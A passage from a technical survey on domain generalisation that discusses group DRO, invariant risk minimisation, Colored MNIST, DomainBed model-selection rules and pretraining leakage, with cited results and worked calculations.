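| Early stopping | ERM | 7.1 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 25.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 74.2 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

With standard training, all four networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, but their worst-group test accuracy ranged from 41.1% to 76.9%. On a plot of test accuracy against training accuracy, they would form a vertical line at the right-hand edge. When every model scores 100% in training, training accuracy can't be used to tell which is better. Average accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. For ERM on Waterbirds, it fell by less than three points between training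 and test, while worst-group accuracy fell by 40.

A model with zero loss on every training example minimises both average loss and worst-group loss, so neither objective favours one perfect fit over another. Group DRO was still 17 points ahead on Waterbirds, but it had no advantage on CelebA.

Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by making the usual penalty on large weights at least a thousand times stronger or by stopping training after a few passes through the data. ERM now fitted the other groups at the expense of the worst one, which lowered its worst-group training accuracy. Worst-group training accuracy stayed much higher with group DRO, and its worst-group test accuracy rose to between 84.6% and 88.3%. Average test accuracy was between 91.8% and 97.4% for all twelve networks.

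The training score is only a rough guide to the test score, even when it is below 100%. On Waterbirds, the group DRO network with early stopping scored 23 points lower than the one with the strong penalty on the training data, but slightly higher on the test data.

Overfitting also remained uneven across groups. In the group DRO network trained on Waterbirds with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest, although scores for such a small group are noisy. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by tuning, so that training would concentrate on small groups. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

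### Why a perfect fit can rule out invariance

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that, for some problems, no algorithm can fit every training example and still ignore shortcut features.

They consider two training environments and a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a vector of d numbers:

x = y μ_c + y θ μ_s + noise.

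The core signal μ_c has the same relation to the label in every environment. The vector μ_s is a shortcut feature orthogonal to μ_c, and its strength θ varies by environment between −1 and 1. The shortcut points to the correct label at θ = 1 and to the wrong one at θ = −1. The noise is Gaussian, with variance σ² in each dimension. The classifier has a weight vector w and predicts the label from the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. There are far more dimensions than training examples, so a classifier can fit every training example.

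A classifier is invariant in this setting if ⟨w, μ_s⟩ = 0, which means that the shortcut has no effect on its output. Wald and colleagues show that several well-known conditions reduce to this one here, including equal losses in both environments, the same distribution of outputs for each label in both, and calibration in both (for example, 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% are positive).

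The theorem concerns classifiers that fit every training example with some margin γ, which can be very small. The first environment has θ = 1, and θ in the second must be above a negative limit that depends on γ and the sample sizes. For any two samples of more than 65 examples, Wald and colleagues construct problems where each of these statements is true with probability at least 99%:

- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that fits them all with a margin.
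- Any algorithm that fits them all with margin γ produces a classifier with an error of at least 1/2 at some value of θ, which is no better than guessing.
- Another algorithm, which does not have to fit every example, keeps the error below any chosen level at every value of θ.

The proof of the second statement has four steps:

1. The error at θ is Q((⟨w, μ_c⟩ + θ⟨w, μ_s⟩)/(σ‖w‖)), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If ⟨w, μ_s⟩ is at least as large as ⟨w, μ_c⟩, setting θ = −1 makes the fraction zero or negative, so the error is at least 1/2.
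2. An algorithm can learn about μ_c and μ_s only from the examples. In many dimensions, any part of w that is not a combination of the examples is almost at right angles to both vectors and barely affects the result. So w is in effect a weighted sum, Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ.
3. The noise in different examples is also almost at right angles, so fitting one example does little to fit another. The classifier therefore has to put weight on many examples from the first environment, and each of them adds a full-strength copy of μ_s. The limit on θ in the second environment stops its examples from cancelling these copies.
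4. The ratio of ⟨w, μ_s⟩ to ⟨w, μ_c⟩ is then at least roughly (‖μ_s‖²/‖μ_c‖²) × N₁γ/√N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the sample sizes. If the shortcut is strong enough compared with the core signal, the ratio exceeds 1.

The perfect fit w = μ_c is also invariant, but the theorem shows that no algorithm can reliably use the training data to pick it out from the other perfect fits.

Fresh examples from the first environment would not reveal the fault, because the shortcut helps there. An environment with θ = −1 is the mirror image of the first, so a model trained and tested in it would do as well as the first model does in its own environment. The difficulty term between the two environments is therefore zero, and any part of the accuracy gap that is not due to overfitting is due to failure to transfer.

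The algorithm that succeeds splits the data from each environment in half and has two stages. The first stage fits one classifier per environment to the first halves. The second stage uses the other halves to choose two weights for combining these classifiers, while requiring positive examples to have the same average output in both environments. With enough data, this requirement cancels the shortcut. The first stage can fit its examples perfectly, but the second cannot memorise its examples because it adjusts only two weights.

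To test whether this carries over to images, Wald and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Waterbirds, using features from a fixed network. They penalised the classifier for missing a larger share of positive examples on one background (land or water) than on the other. The penalty reduced this gap when there were few features, but stopped working at about 1,000 features, where the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. A two-stage version reduced the gap by an average of 20%, however many features there were. The effect is modest, and the experiment tested only backgrounds seen in training.

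The theorem means that a method that always fits its training data with a margin cannot have a general guarantee of invariance. It does not show that every model with perfect training accuracy will fail, because it covers linear classifiers on problems chosen to produce the result. Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO network reached 76.9% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group after fitting all its training data.

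### Where in the network transfer fails

A reference model measures the failure to transfer without showing which part of the network is responsible. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, investigate this by refitting only the last layer. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of features, and the last layer turns the features into a label. With the earlier layers fixed, they define four errors:

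- e₀ is the network's error in the training environments, measured on fresh examples.
- e₁ is the lowest error that any last layer could have in the held-out environments.
- e₂ is the held-out error of the last layer that does best on the training and held-out environments together.
- e₃ is the network's own held-out error.

The held-out error is then e₃ = e₀ + (e₁ − e₀) + (e₂ − e₁) + (e₃ − e₂).

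| Term | Their name for it | What a large value means |
|---|---|---|
| e₀ | Training set underfitting | The network does badly even in the training environments |
| e₁ − e₀ | Test set inseparability | The features do not separate the labels in the new environments |
| e₂ − e₁ | Training-test misalignment | The features separate the labels in each environment, but no single last layer works for all |
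| e₃ − e₂ | Classifier non-invariance | A last layer that works for all exists, but training did not find it |

Because e₀ is measured on fresh examples, it already includes the effect of overfitting, so overfitting is not a separate term. Inseparability can reflect difficulty, because the labels may be hard to separate in the new environment with any features. It can also reflect failure to transfer, because the earlier layers may have discarded features that matter there. Distinguishing the two requires a reference model with its own earlier layers.

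Galstyan and colleagues applied this breakdown of the error to ERM and six methods designed to generalise to new environments. On a version of Colored MNIST in which each environment has its own colours for the digits, most methods had an error above 80% in the held-out environment. Underfitting and inseparability were close to zero, so the features separated the digits within each environment, and the error came from misalignment, classifier non-invariance or both. The exception was a method that penalises features for carrying information about the environment. With a strong penalty, its error was 9% in both the training and held-out environments. With a weaker penalty, its held-out error stayed above 70% throughout training, but the cause changed from underfitting to a mixture of the other three terms, which held-out accuracy alone would not have shown.

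On Camelyon17, inseparability was the largest term for the networks that did best. Features that carried less information about the hospital were not associated with lower error. However, in a more recent experiment by Makino and colleagues, a penalty of this kind raised held-out accuracy on the same dataset, which suggests that the outcome depends on the method.

Galstyan and colleagues then took fixed features from a network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs and trained only the last layer on Camelyon17. With ERM, the error was 7.7% at one held-out hospital and 13.8% at the other, compared with 28.7% and 16.4% for a network trained from scratch. They suggest that fixing the features prevented training from damaging them. However, the two networks also differed in design and pretraining, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from fixing the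 features.

The estimates of the terms are also imprecise. For the second hospital, Galstyan and colleagues estimated that the lowest possible error for a last layer on the fixed features was 12.3%, but one of the layers they trained had an error of 9.7%. Their search had missed a better layer, so small differences between the terms are unreliable.

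## Why a model can do well in every training environment and fail in a new one

A model can fail in a new environment even if it has memorised nothing and the new environment is no harder than the old ones. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues designed Colored MNIST, the red and green digits described earlier, to show this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The dataset is simple enough to work out the important accuracies by hand.

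### Two rules for Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, so a rule that uses only shape is right only 75% of the time. A rule that uses only colour can do better in training because they chose each image's colour to match its label after the flip, red for label 1 (mostly digits 5 to 9) and green for label 0. They then swapped the colour of 10% of the images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the held-out environment. The table compares the two rules.

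| Rule | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Average, training | Worst, training | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Colour | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The colour rule is ten points ahead on average training accuracy and five ahead on worst training accuracy, but 65 points behind in the held-out environment. More data would not help, since these are accuracies on fresh examples. A model trained in the held-out environment could score 0.90 by reversing the colour rule, so that environment is not harder. In the terms of the previous section, the drop of 0.75 is a difficulty of −0.05 plus a failure to transfer of 0.80.

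A model that uses both features has the same problem. When colour and shape point to different labels, colour is right about 65% of the time in the pooled training data, so the most accurate rule follows colour on every image. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) confirms this for a version of the problem with one bit for shape and one for colour. The ERM model is less confident when the bits disagree, but the label it predicts always matches the colour, so it is wrong 90% of the time in the held-out environment.

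### A line that slopes downwards

Now consider a model that uses colour on a random share q of the images and shape on the rest. Its accuracies are:

- training environments: 0.75 + 0.15q and 0.75 + 0.05q
- average over the training environments: 0.75 + 0.10q
- held-out environment: 0.75 − 0.65q

As q rises from 0 to 1, the point on the plot moves along a straight line from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.85, 0.10). The slope is −0.65/0.10 = −6.5, so held-out accuracy falls by 6.5 percentage points for each point gained in average training accuracy. With worst training accuracy on the horizontal axis, the slope is −13. A model with an average training accuracy of 0.79 is no better than guessing in the held-out environment. A developer who chose q to maximise either training score would set it to 1, which gives the lowest held-out accuracy.

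### What the worst training score guarantees

Training for the worst environment, as group DRO does, doesn't help here, because the colour rule also has the better worst-environment score in training. A short proof shows what that score does guarantee.

A mixture of the training environments draws each example from environment e with probability λₑ, where the weights λₑ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Its distribution is P = Σ λₑPₑ.

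1. The accuracy of f is the total probability of the pairs (x, y) that f labels correctly. It is therefore linear in the distribution: acc(f, P) = Σ λₑ acc(f, e).
2. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest term, so acc(f, P) is at least min acc(f, e).
3. Putting all the weight on the worst environment gives exactly min acc(f, e).

The lowest accuracy over all mixtures therefore equals the worst training-environment accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) gives the same result for the loss. The accuracy result guarantees that the colour rule has an accuracy of at least 0.80 wherever colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time. For a medical model, the guarantee would cover a new hospital whose cases were a mixture of those at the training hospitals.

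The guarantee fails if any weight is negative, because step 2 no longer holds. The held-out environment in Colored MNIST is 8 times the second training environment minus 7 times the first, so the colour rule's accuracy there is 8 × 0.80 − 7 × 0.90 = 0.10. Changing the weights in training does not help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, a model with the lowest worst-environment loss is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule's accuracy under every such average is between 0.80 and 0.90, which is higher than the shape rule's 0.75.

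The set of mixtures depends on how the developer divides the data. Suppose one training environment contained every image whose colour agrees with its label, and the other contained the rest. The colour rule would score 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while the shape rule would score 0.75 in both. The shortcut would now show up in the worst training score, and the held-out environment would be an ordinary mixture of 10% from the first and 90% from the second.

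Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, look for such divisions automatically. They first train an ordinary model, then divide the examples into two parts so that the relation between the model's outputs and the labels differs as much as possible between them. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation (described below) worked better with these divisions than with the original environments. Their approach depends on the first model relying mainly on the shortcut, as it does on Colored MNIST, but a developer could not assume this in general.

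### Two ways to reach beyond the mixtures

Risk extrapolation, the method of Krueger and colleagues, allows some negative weights. With m training environments and a lower limit λ_min on the weights, one version minimises

(1 − mλ_min) max Rᵉ(f) + λ_min Σ Rᵉ(f).

A limit of 0 gives the ordinary worst-environment loss. With two environments and a limit of −7, the expression becomes 8 times the higher loss minus 7 times the lower. If the loss is the error rate, the colour rule scores 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, which equals its held-out error, and the shape rule scores 0.25. Any limit below −0.5 gives the shape rule a lower score than the colour rule.

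Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler and more stable. It minimises Σ Rᵉ(f) + β Var(Rᵉ(f)), where Var is the variance across the training environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is positive for the colour rule, because its error differs between those environments, and zero for the shape rule.

Both versions extend only the differences already present among the training environments. Two environments that differ only in how often colour matches the label give no information about a new style of handwriting. Equalising losses can also be the wrong aim. If one hospital's labels are noisier than another's, the method may worsen predictions at the hospital with cleaner labels. The method performed poorly in simulations where the noise varied between environments.

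Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training environment. It splits the model into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that turns them into a prediction, and it solves

min over Φ and w of Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e.

Colour does not meet this condition because a red digit has the label 1 with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so the best predicted probability differs. Shape meets it because the label matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both. The condition excludes colour only if the loss depends on the predicted probability. If the loss counted only errors, the rule "red means 1" would be the best use of colour in both environments, and colour would meet the condition too.

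The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1, which multiplies the model's output by a number w fixed at 1. For each environment, it adds a penalty equal to λ times the squared slope of that environment's loss with respect to w. A colour model that is 85% confident is penalised in both environments, because more confidence would lower its loss in one and less confidence would lower it in the other.

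The table combines the results of Arjovsky and colleagues with those of Krueger and colleagues, who used the same settings. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training method | Training environments | Held-out environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Worst-environment loss | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Risk extrapolation, negative weights | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Risk extrapolation, variance penalty | 71.5 | 68.7 |
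| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The first two methods exceed 85% accuracy in training. No rule could average more than 85% on fresh examples, so their networks must have memorised some of the flipped labels. Training for the worst environment improved held-out accuracy by only five points. IRM's two scores are roughly what a model would get by using colour on 5% of images and a shape rule with 70% accuracy on the rest. Krueger and colleagues warn that some of these results came from tuning on the test environment, so those results show what the methods can do with help a developer would not normally have.

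### How later work judged invariant risk minimisation

Most later evaluations were unfavourable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each Colored MNIST environment in turn and averaged the three scores. When they chose each method's settings by accuracy in the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they chose the settings using data from the held-out environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. So IRM can find a model that relies on shape, but a developer who selects by training-environment accuracy will discard it for one that uses colour. Risk extrapolation, also selected by training-environment accuracy, scored 52.1% in Krueger and colleagues' own test.

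*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data with some features that keep their relation to the label across environments and d others, called shortcuts here, that do not. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant model when there are more than d training environments, and otherwise relies on shortcuts. Colored MNIST is a favourable case because it has two training environments and only one shortcut, whereas data from a few hospitals that differ in dozens of ways would have more shortcuts than environments.

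In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a model can nearly minimise the penalised loss and closely match the best invariant model on the training distribution, yet behave like ERM in environments far enough from the training ones. If the shortcuts are reversed in those environments, the model's accuracy is close to zero. The same argument applies to risk extrapolation.

The approximation can also do worse than ERM. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the held-out one. The held-out squared loss is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the linear form of IRM that IRMv1 approximates. All three models make the same decisions and have an accuracy of 0.90 in every environment. They differ only in confidence, which an accuracy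 plot would not show.

Criticism of IRM has continued. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as generalising poorly in both theory and experiments, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report a result more favourable to IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They added shortcuts to three text datasets in three ways, varied the strength of each shortcut between two training environments, and reversed it in the test environment. In all nine cases, IRM's held-out accuracy was higher than ERM's, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and its in-distribution accuracy was lower, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. In one case, the task was to predict whether readers had found a book review helpful, and the shortcut was a set of inserted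 words. ERM scored 81.4% in distribution and 11.7% on the held-out reviews, while IRM scored 75.8% and 67.2%.

They also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the usual pattern 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test environment. Average held-out accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM.

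These experiments suit IRM in two ways. Grunenwald and colleagues made the shortcut's strength vary between the training environments, and when they removed that variation, IRM became equivalent to ERM. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which avoids much of the trouble that arises when a large network can fit every training example. IRM looks useful when the training environments are known to expose the shortcut, but the evidence that it helps with environments that weren't chosen for this is much weaker.

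### Why networks learn shortcuts they do not need

In Colored MNIST, colour is the more accurate feature in training, so we should expect a network to use it. But networks also rely on the background in many real tasks where shape is enough to determine the label, such as telling cows from camels. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) identify two reasons for this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*.

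In the tasks studied, a reliable feature predicts the label perfectly in every environment. The shortcut is either +1 or −1 and matches the sign of the label with probability p in training. The analysis begins with the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

In experiments on images, the weights needed to separate the classes by the reliable feature grew with the number of training examples, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. Using the reliable feature for all the examples therefore requires large weights. The classifier can instead use the shortcut for the majority of examples, where it works, and rely on the reliable feature mainly for the minority. Because the minority contains few examples, the total weight is smaller, so the max-margin criterion selects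 this solution.

Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority by the reliable feature alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything that way. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's weight w_s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is below 1/16, w_s is above 0.5. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the output for a majority example by more than 1, which is enough to misclassify any that had only the minimum margin. If the shortcut is unrelated to the label, r is close to 1 and w_s must be close to 0. In a test on handwritten digits, held-out accuracy with the shortcut reversed fell steadily as p rose from 0.5 to 1.

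The other reason is that gradient descent is slow to correct early reliance on the shortcut, even when the max-margin classifier would ignore it. At the start of training, every example has about the same influence, so the first steps increase the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. As the model starts to classify the examples correctly, their gradients shrink, and later steps do little to undo the early ones. The shortcut's influence relative to the reliable feature falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and starts from a higher level when p is larger. At that rate, the influence left at step 1,000 would not halve until about step 1,000,000.

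To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started with data in which the shortcut was unrelated to the label, then duplicated the examples where the shortcut agreed with the label until they outnumbered the rest by ten to one. Duplicating examples does not change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, both on digits and on photographs.

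The theory covers linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, and the paper stresses that failure has other causes, which can be hard to anticipate. For example, in one of its experiments, most of the training images of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no relation between tint and label. When every test image had a green tint, accuracy fell by at least 20 points.

### When a held-out environment exposes a shortcut

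The colour rule fails in the held-out environment of Colored MNIST because the relation between colour and label is reversed there. If colour instead agreed with the label at some other rate c, the model that uses colour on a share q of the images would have a held-out accuracy of 0.75 + (c − 0.75)q, and the slope of the line on the plot would be (c − 0.75)/0.10.

| Rate at which colour agrees with the label (c) | Held-out accuracy, colour rule | Held-out accuracy, shape rule | Slope |
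|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −2.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | −6.5 |

When c is 0.85, every model lies on the diagonal and the colour rule has the highest point, so it appears to be the best model even though it is the worst. Hwang and colleagues' example with rates of 90%, 85% and 80% is such a case. When c is between 0.75 and 0.85, the colour rule's accuracy drops, which is a warning, but it still ranks first. The ranking reverses only when c is below 0.75, because colour is then less reliable than shape.

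A held-out hospital with the same scanners and referral rules as the training hospitals may reveal very little about whether a model relies on a shortcut, however many patients it contributes. Experiments on many models could show whether the held-out environments in standard benchmarks differ enough from the training environments. Even a shortcut that fails at a new hospital may cause errors for too few patients there to lower average accuracy noticeably. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it without finding a hospital where it fails. Grunenwald and colleagues built test sets with the shortcut reversed, and developers can do the same with any feature they can edit or resample.

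## When an environment counts as held out

A hospital's images can influence a model even when they are left out of the training set. The developer may have chosen between versions of the model by their scores on those images, or researchers may have spent years keeping the methods that do well on them. The network may also have started from weights trained on similar images. Any of these can raise the held-out score without making the model better at other new hospitals.

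### Choosing by the held-out score

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model with different settings, tests them all on 1,000 patients from a held-out hospital and reports the best score. If every version has a true accuracy of 0.85 there, each score has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000) ≈ 0.011. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer would report about 0.87. In practice, the versions make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate would usually be smaller.

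Testing more patients shrinks that excess but does not solve a second problem. If the versions really differ, the best one at this hospital may rely on something specific to the hospital, in which case its score is accurate there but too high as an estimate for the next hospital. Choosing when to stop training by the held-out score has the same effect, because every saved checkpoint is another version to choose from.

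### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers on generalising to new environments did not explain how their settings were chosen. They built DomainBed, software that compares training methods under identical conditions, and argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. DomainBed includes three such rules, and any such rule depends on an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones.

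| Rule | How it chooses settings | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | Highest accuracy on examples set aside from all the training environments | The new environment resembles the training ones |
| Leave-one-environment-out validation | Highest average accuracy when each training environment in turn is left out of training, followed by retraining on all of them | All environments come from one meta-distribution |
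| Test-environment selection, or "oracle" | Highest accuracy on examples set aside from the test environment | The developer has labelled data from the test environment |

Only the third rule uses the test environment, which therefore stops being held out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this rule a valid way to benchmark, but it suggests how much a better rule might gain. To limit the test environment's influence, they evaluate each method on it only 20 times, once per choice of settings, and do not allow any choice of when to stop training.

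"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports results for nine methods on seven datasets, from 45,900 trained networks. The table gives some of the accuracies on test environments, in per cent. Terra Incognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras, and Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles.

| | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out | Test-environment selection |
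|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, average of seven datasets | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM, average of seven datasets | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| ERM, Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| ERM, Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| ERM, Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |

IRM is a point behind ERM under the first rule and slightly ahead under the third. A paper that chose IRM's settings on the test environment but ERM's by the first rule would report a gain of 2.2 points. If it chose both on the test environment, the gain would be 0.3 points.

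Leave-one-environment-out validation did worst, even though it looks closest to the real task. Most of its deficit comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages 69.5% under training-environment validation and 68.7% under leave-one-environment-out validation. Colored MNIST has only three environments, so once one is the test environment and another is left out, each trial model trains on a single environment and cannot learn that the reliability of colour varies. Training-environment validation, however, picks the wrong model whenever in-distribution and held-out accuracy conflict.

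On Office-Home, choosing models by their accuracy on the test environment (the oracle rule) gave a slightly lower score than the first rule. The difference is within the margin of error, but the oracle is not a strict upper limit in DomainBed because it doesn't allow a choice of checkpoint, while the other rules do.

### ERM as the method to beat

The study is best known for finding that no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than a point under any one rule. ERM also beat the best published results on several datasets, for example by 1.2 points on PACS. The comparison with published results is less informative about the methods, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ERM a larger network and stronger data augmentation than much of the earlier work had used. It does suggest that better ordinary training improved accuracy by at least as much as many papers had attributed to special methods.

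The finding has held up fairly well for methods that only change the training objective. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) report 410,400 experiments on using a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking. They chose settings by training-environment validation and tested on new datasets and new phone positions on the body. None of the 12 alternative objectives was significantly better than ERM on average in either test.

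Combining a modified version of ERM with changes to the network did better, by up to 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 points at new positions. However, Napoli and Borin ranked the 260 combinations in their design by held-out accuracy, so the leads of the best ones are probably somewhat too large. Choosing checkpoints by training-environment validation achieved only 53% of the gain available from choosing them by held-out accuracy on new datasets, and 26% at new positions. Some of the missing gain would have been luck, but choosing the model is clearly still a large part of the problem.

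Other kinds of method now beat ERM more reliably. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes ensembles and weight averaging, which combine several trained networks, as outperforming ERM on DomainBed's datasets, but they require training many models. The difference is larger when the network starts from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions on hundreds of millions of web images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on five DomainBed datasets in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). ERM averaged 65.5%, while CLIPood, a method that keeps the network close to its original weights, averaged 78.1%. CLIP scored 71.5% without fine-tuning, so ERM made it worse. The study used the settings recommended for each method instead of running the same search for all of them, so the comparison is less controlled than DomainBed's, but a 13-point gap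 is hard to explain by settings alone.

The pretrained starting point can also determine whether a new objective looks useful. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method beat ERM by two to four points on three datasets when the pretrained layers were kept fixed. In a test on PACS photographs with the whole network fine-tuned, the method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%.

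Papers still differ in which data they use to select models. According to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for activity recognition, most studies in that field use training-environment validation. But *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports DomainBed results under test-environment selection, and *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its settings on the test data, following earlier work. *PEER pressure* also repeated its comparison with validation data from other sources, and its method still scored higher. The label "DomainBed" does not specify the selection rule, so readers need to check it before comparing numbers from different papers.

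### Reusing the same benchmark

A developer can follow the first rule and still benefit from earlier use of the test environments. PACS has been in use since 2017, and researchers tend to publish and build on the methods that score well on it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the range of settings a search covers may also come from someone's experience of what works on the test environments.

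Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, separates choosing settings from designing the rule that chooses them. The study trained networks with 64 settings for every test environment in VLCS and Office-Home, and used the held-out results to design a new rule:

1. Keep the 16 settings with the highest training-environment validation accuracy.
2. For each of them, leave out one training environment at a time and record the accuracy on it.
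3. Choose the setting with the highest mean accuracy minus the standard deviation across those environments.

Zaveri then froze the rule and applied it to 14 test environments in two datasets not used in its design. Compared with plain training-environment validation, the rule gained 0.10 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96, and did worse in nine of the 14 environments. The interval is too wide to rule out a small benefit. Still, a rule built on complete held-out results from two benchmarks did not clearly help on two others, and no one could have learned this from scores on the first two.

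Two remedies limit how much a developer can learn from a reused test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest using an idea from differential privacy and adding random noise to each accuracy before the developer sees it, so that there is little reason to pursue small differences between versions. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model in several environments at once, because one choice of settings must then suit them all. They measured the advantage of test-environment selection over training-environment validation, first choosing settings separately for each environment and then making one choice for three environments. In four groups of environments, the advantage shrank by between 35% and 79%. In the group where it had been largest, it fell from 1.26 points to 0.72, so the remedy is only partial.

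### Pretrained weights

Most image networks in these comparisons start from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. When the test environment also consists of photographs, the network has already learned from very similar images. Yu and colleagues investigated this by comparing linear probing, which trains only the last layer and keeps the pretrained features, with fine-tuning on the same environments, which changes the whole network and so makes more use of the training environments.

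On Office-Home, linear probing scored 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. On PACS, the two were about level when photographs were held out (97.7% and 97.4%), but linear probing was 31 points behind when sketches were held out. In most cases, the more a test environment resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues interpret this as information leaking from the pretrained weights. They acknowledge that fine-tuning can also damage good features, which would produce a similar pattern. Under either explanation, a high score on held-out photographs is weak evidence of what the model learned from the training environments.

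They propose comparing methods using initial weights that are either random or self-supervised, meaning learned from images without labels. With one set of self-supervised weights, fine-tuning beat linear probing on Office-Home by 57.3% to 43.4%. Self-supervised weights avoid the leaked labels, but the network has still been trained on the photographs.

Switching to self-supervised weights in the same type of network also changed the ranking of the ten methods. Fishr fell from third to eighth and RSC rose from seventh to second, while SWAD, which averages weights during training, stayed first. Such rankings are fragile because the differences between methods are small. In a second network with self-supervised weights, the methods ranked second to seventh were within 0.4 points of one another.

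### Taking the environment out of the pretraining data

CLIP, which classifies a picture by finding the label whose text fits it best, does well on sketches and paintings. Many papers have treated this as out-of-distribution generalisation, although CLIP's training images come from the web, which includes many sketches and paintings. An early check, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), removed the training images most similar to the test images, and CLIP trained on the rest still generalised well.

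Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, showed that this check had removed copies of test images without removing the environment. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other images with simplified textures. They therefore removed the whole category:

1. They labelled 19,000 web images, and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous.
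2. They trained classifiers on these labels and set a strict threshold, at which 98% of the images accepted as natural really were natural.
3. They applied the classifiers to about 200 million web images, which left 57 million natural ones.
4. They trained CLIP from scratch on those images, and on other sets of the same size, and tested it on versions of the test sets that they had cleaned in the same way.

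| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

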